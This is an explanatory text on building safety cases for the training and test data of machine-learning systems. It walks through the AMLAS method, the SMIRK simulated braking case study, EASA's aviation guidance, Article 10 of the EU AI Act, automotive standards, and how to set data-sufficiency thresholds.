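A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write one because they cannot prove that a whole car or aircraft is free of danger. Similarly, no method can certify that a dataset is free of side effects. A safety case sets out each step of the reasoning, so an assessor can dispute a particular claim about the data.

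### From a system requirement to a test

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building such an argument for a component that learns from data. The method starts from the dangers of the whole system. The developers turn a safety requirement, such as finding the pedestrians at a crossing, into measurable requirements for the model, such as detecting any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. They then work out what the data must contain for a model to learn this, produce the data, and test the trained model on examples its developers have never seen.

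The part of the safety case about data has one main claim, that the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model. Two claims support it:

- Data that meet the written requirements make it possible to build a model that is safe enough.
- The datasets meet those requirements.

The developer justifies the data requirements in a report, often with the help of expert review and statistical analysis. To show that the data meet those requirements, the developer provides a log of every decision made in generating the data and the results of checks on the finished sets. Hawkins and colleagues do not claim that good data guarantee a safe model, so the safety case also needs evidence from the model's training and tests.

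The claim about the requirements is harder to support than the claim about the datasets. The CoinRun levels could have met any number of requirements about obstacles and scenery, and the agents would still have learned to run to the right unless someone had also required the coin's position to vary between levels.

### Four properties of data

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties, which overlap with Banks and Ashmore's nine areas.

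| Property | Question for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| relevant | Do the data match the intended surroundings and equipment? | images taken from the height and angle of the car's own camera, not from the air |
| complete | Do the data cover every listed kind of variation? | images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights and under street lighting |
| accurate | Do labels and measurements match the truth? | a pedestrian's recorded position is the part of the body nearest the road |
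| balanced | Are the examples suitably distributed? | a stated share of women, which would have exposed a kidney-failure dataset that was 93.6% male |

Accurate labels can matter a great deal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30% fewer errors after the three specialists labelling the images stopped voting on each one and instead discussed their disagreements until they reached a decision.

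A dataset usually cannot cover every combination of conditions. For a system that recognises 43 road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. A developer may find that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. AMLAS allows such gaps if the developer lists them and explains why the system is still safe. This makes the method workable, but the strength of the safety case then depends on how sound those explanations are.

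AMLAS also allows simulated data where real data would be too dangerous or expensive to collect. The developer should record the simulator's settings, and the simulator may need its own approval. The developer must also identify how the simulation differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety. This is difficult because the developer cannot use unlabelled recordings to detect when a simulator attaches wrong targets to realistic inputs.

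The team that collects the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. It has to hide these data from the developers, who could otherwise train on the difficult examples and fix those cases without fixing the general weakness.

### SMIRK, a braking system for a simulated car

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to an emergency-braking system called SMIRK and published the whole safety case with the code. SMIRK runs in a virtual Audi in Pro-SiVIC, ESI's driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5s checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from its training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection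 passes these checks, the car brakes.

The team chose a very narrow operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line.

The team scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, or 4,928 in all, to make the training and test images. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or right at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it walks along the road. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road, to test whether SMIRK brakes for things that are not people. The simulator recorded ten images a second and supplied the exact outline of each pedestrian. A script used these outlines to compute the target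 boxes.

The team divided the scenarios by figure:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Other shapes | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| development | man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | cylinder | 1,868 |
| internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | sphere, cone | 1,272 |
| verification | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid | 1,888 |

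The validation set contained 27,843 images, about a fifth of the development data, so the full development set must have had roughly 139,000.

### Checking SMIRK's data against its requirements

SMIRK has 20 data requirements, and a table links them to the safety requirements they support. The requirements and scripts are public, so anyone can compare the two.

| Property | Requirement | What the scripts provide |
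|---|---|---|
| relevant | pedestrians of a type that may appear in the domain | eight figures from the simulator's catalogue |
| complete | every pace from standing still to 15 km/h | speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second |
| complete | pedestrians who are partly hidden | pedestrians partly outside the picture |
| balanced | fairness with respect to gender and age | three women, four men and one boy |
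| accurate | each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large | boxes computed from exact outlines |

The scripted pedestrians all walk at 1 metre per second or faster, but the requirement and some of the final tests also include pedestrians who are standing still. The car is stationary in every script that generates the data, although the finished system has to work at up to 70 km/h.

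The "relevant" row shows a more basic weakness. The team decided which people occur in SMIRK's world by looking at the simulator's catalogue instead of observing traffic or studying accident records. The catalogue has no girls or female road workers, so their absence does not count as a gap. This is reasonable for a system that will only drive in the simulator, but on a real road it would make the claim of completeness circular.

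The datasets are separated much more strictly than usual. No figure appears in more than one set, and the company that tested the model had no part in developing it. A random split of the images would have put nearly identical frames from the same scene into both the training and test sets. But the verification data contain only three figures. Even if the team had drawn them at random from all pedestrians, and the detector had handled all three perfectly, it could still fail on up to 63% of figures, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63). The 1,848 scenarios with these figures provide good evidence of how well the detector handles different angles and distances, but little evidence of how well it handles differences in people's appearance.

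### SMIRK's tests and what they support

To test the detector, the team compared its boxes with the correct ones. The score for each image is

(area of overlap) / (total area covered by the two boxes),

and a box with a score below 0.5 counts as a false detection. One published example scores only 0.3, probably because a single visible pixel below the pedestrian's arm makes the reference box much larger. The test counts this as a false positive, although braking would have been correct. The team therefore also tested the whole braking system.

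These system tests consist of 38 scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape. The team repeated them with random changes of up to 10% and added three tests based on the written requirements. It chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations. These 25 cannot cover every pair of conditions, although the team says they do. Six pedestrian figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of these. The published list contains 21 of the 30, and one of the missing pairs is a child walking straight towards the car.

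The results led the team to switch off the anomaly detector for objects less than 10 metres away, because it was too unreliable on close-up images. Overall, Borg and colleagues consider the evidence sufficient for SMIRK's learned component.

Their conclusion applies to a simulated car on a simulated road. They did not need to address the sim-to-real gap, because SMIRK operates in Pro-SiVIC, the same simulator that generated its data. In a real car, false alarms would be a particular concern. Gauerhof's detector mistook statues and signposts for people, but SMIRK's world contains no such objects, and cylinders appear in only 0.23% of the development images. Borg and colleagues say that using simulated data especially limits the validity of the examples without pedestrians. They also found that even this very simple domain required a large safety case.

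### What the European aviation agency expects

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, set out its expectations for learned systems in a March 2024 concept paper. A company seeking approval has to write requirements for its data, divide the data into training, validation and test sets, and check them at every step. The requirements cover the data's origin, accuracy and labelling, and three properties of the datasets.

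To show that the data set is complete, the company can count the examples in each combination of conditions, as in the collision-avoidance studies. EASA acknowledges that it is hard to get reliable information about how often each condition occurs.

To be representative, a dataset must have examples in the right proportions, and they must be drawn independently. The company should decide what it requires before choosing a statistical test, because otherwise it could look for a test that its data happen to pass. For images, EASA suggests using a program to estimate whether a dataset belongs to the intended domain. The company would have to show that the program accepts suitable data and rejects unsuitable data.

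To keep testing independent, developers of safety-related systems need a test set that shares no examples with the training and validation sets. EASA may accept some overlap for less critical uses. If poor test results lead a developer to change its data or training, it may need a new test set.

EASA expects each of the three datasets to be complete and representative. SMIRK's development set would probably fail this condition because it has no children, although using different figures for development and testing makes the test more independent. With only eight figures, the team could not make the sets both representative and independent. It would need several figures of each kind, such as children and construction workers, so that each set could include different ones. Generating more images from a small catalogue of figures does not solve this problem.

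Companies may use synthetic data, such as output from digital twins, to fill gaps in a dataset. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example for flight at or beyond the aircraft's limits. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a model that takes more computation to run. Their test sets may be made entirely with a high-fidelity model. This makes sense because the imitated model defines the correct answer, as the table did for the collision-avoidance networks.

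The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has since turned this work into proposed rules. In a paper presented in September, EASA (2026) says it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that this proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published a draft of the next concept paper. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Comments on it closed on 12 August.

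### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 10 sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people on whom the system will be used, and suit the place and setting of use. A combination of datasets can meet these conditions.

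The Act uses "representative" more loosely than the engineering methods do, because it does not require developers to set target proportions and measure the data against them. The word "sufficiently" weakens the requirement further. Developers must also avoid errors and gaps, but only as far as possible.

More specifically, Article 10 requires developers to consider where the data came from, how they were labelled and cleaned, what is missing, and what they are supposed to measure. This last requirement could have exposed the problem with the hospital algorithm, because its developers would have had to state that they were using cost to measure the need for care. Developers must also look for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as happens when a model learns from earlier models' output. EASA reproduces this clause in its slides on the aviation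 proposal.

The article applies to both synthetic and recorded data. The version adopted in 2024 mentions synthetic data only in connection with privacy. It allows a developer to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 10 affects aircraft and cars only indirectly, because EU authorities have to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries.

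### Standards for road vehicles

The car industry standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in unusual clothes. According to Borg and colleagues, developers following the standard verify that the car copes with known dangerous situations, then search for others and estimate the risk from those they have not found. The process is the same for simulated and recorded training data.

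A simulator is well suited to known dangers because it can repeat them thousands of times with small changes. It is less useful for finding unknown ones because it contains only what someone has put into it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles and addresses datasets more directly. Abbaspour and colleagues used it as the basis for a dataset safety framework that covers how data is collected, labelled and maintained. Borg and colleagues note that standards such as ISO 21448 set only high-level requirements. Each company decides how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient, so a company that uses simulated data has to make its own case for the simulator.

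### Required properties without required numbers

These texts name the properties that data should have but rarely state how much is enough. A developer with 20 images taken on wet nights could call its data complete, and an assessor would have no official minimum to cite against that claim. Developers also write the requirements for their data, so they could choose ones that the data already meet.

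The usual view is that the right performance threshold depends on the use. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is much less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, although both count as one error. The MLEAP Consortium's research project for EASA used different targets for its three test cases. A system that transcribes air traffic control was allowed to get up to 10% of words wrong, one that inspects aircraft for damage needed 95% accuracy, and a collision-avoidance network had to match its table completely.

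EASA does ask for one number, a limit on how much worse a model could do in use than in development. One formula it gives for the limit is

√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. For SMIRK's detector, we can use its 7.5 million adjustable weights as a rough value for d. Keeping the limit to five percentage points would then take about 27 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such formulas often demand an unreasonable amount of data for neural networks.

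A large test set gives a much better limit, because the complexity of the model no longer matters. With n independent test examples, a standard formula is

√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)],

which gives 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure. But neither formula allows for the sim-to-real gap, so a limit calculated from simulated examples does not apply to a real road.

The reply is therefore right about universal thresholds, but a developer still has to set one for a particular system. If a braking system may miss at most one pedestrian in a thousand on wet nights, the developer needs about 3,000 independent wet-night tests without a miss to support that limit with 95% confidence. The number of tests follows from the tolerated risk, which AMLAS suggests taking from existing systems, safety standards, or the views of experts and users. SMIRK's team moved towards this by replacing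 the word "sufficient" in earlier data requirements with more specific conditions, such as distances from 10 to 100 metres.

The developer still has an interest in choosing a lenient threshold. This would be harder to do if the threshold were fixed before anyone collected the data and someone outside the development team reviewed the choice. An assessor could then reject the 20 images of wet nights because they fall short of the developer's own figure, and the only remaining dispute would be whether that figure was strict enough.
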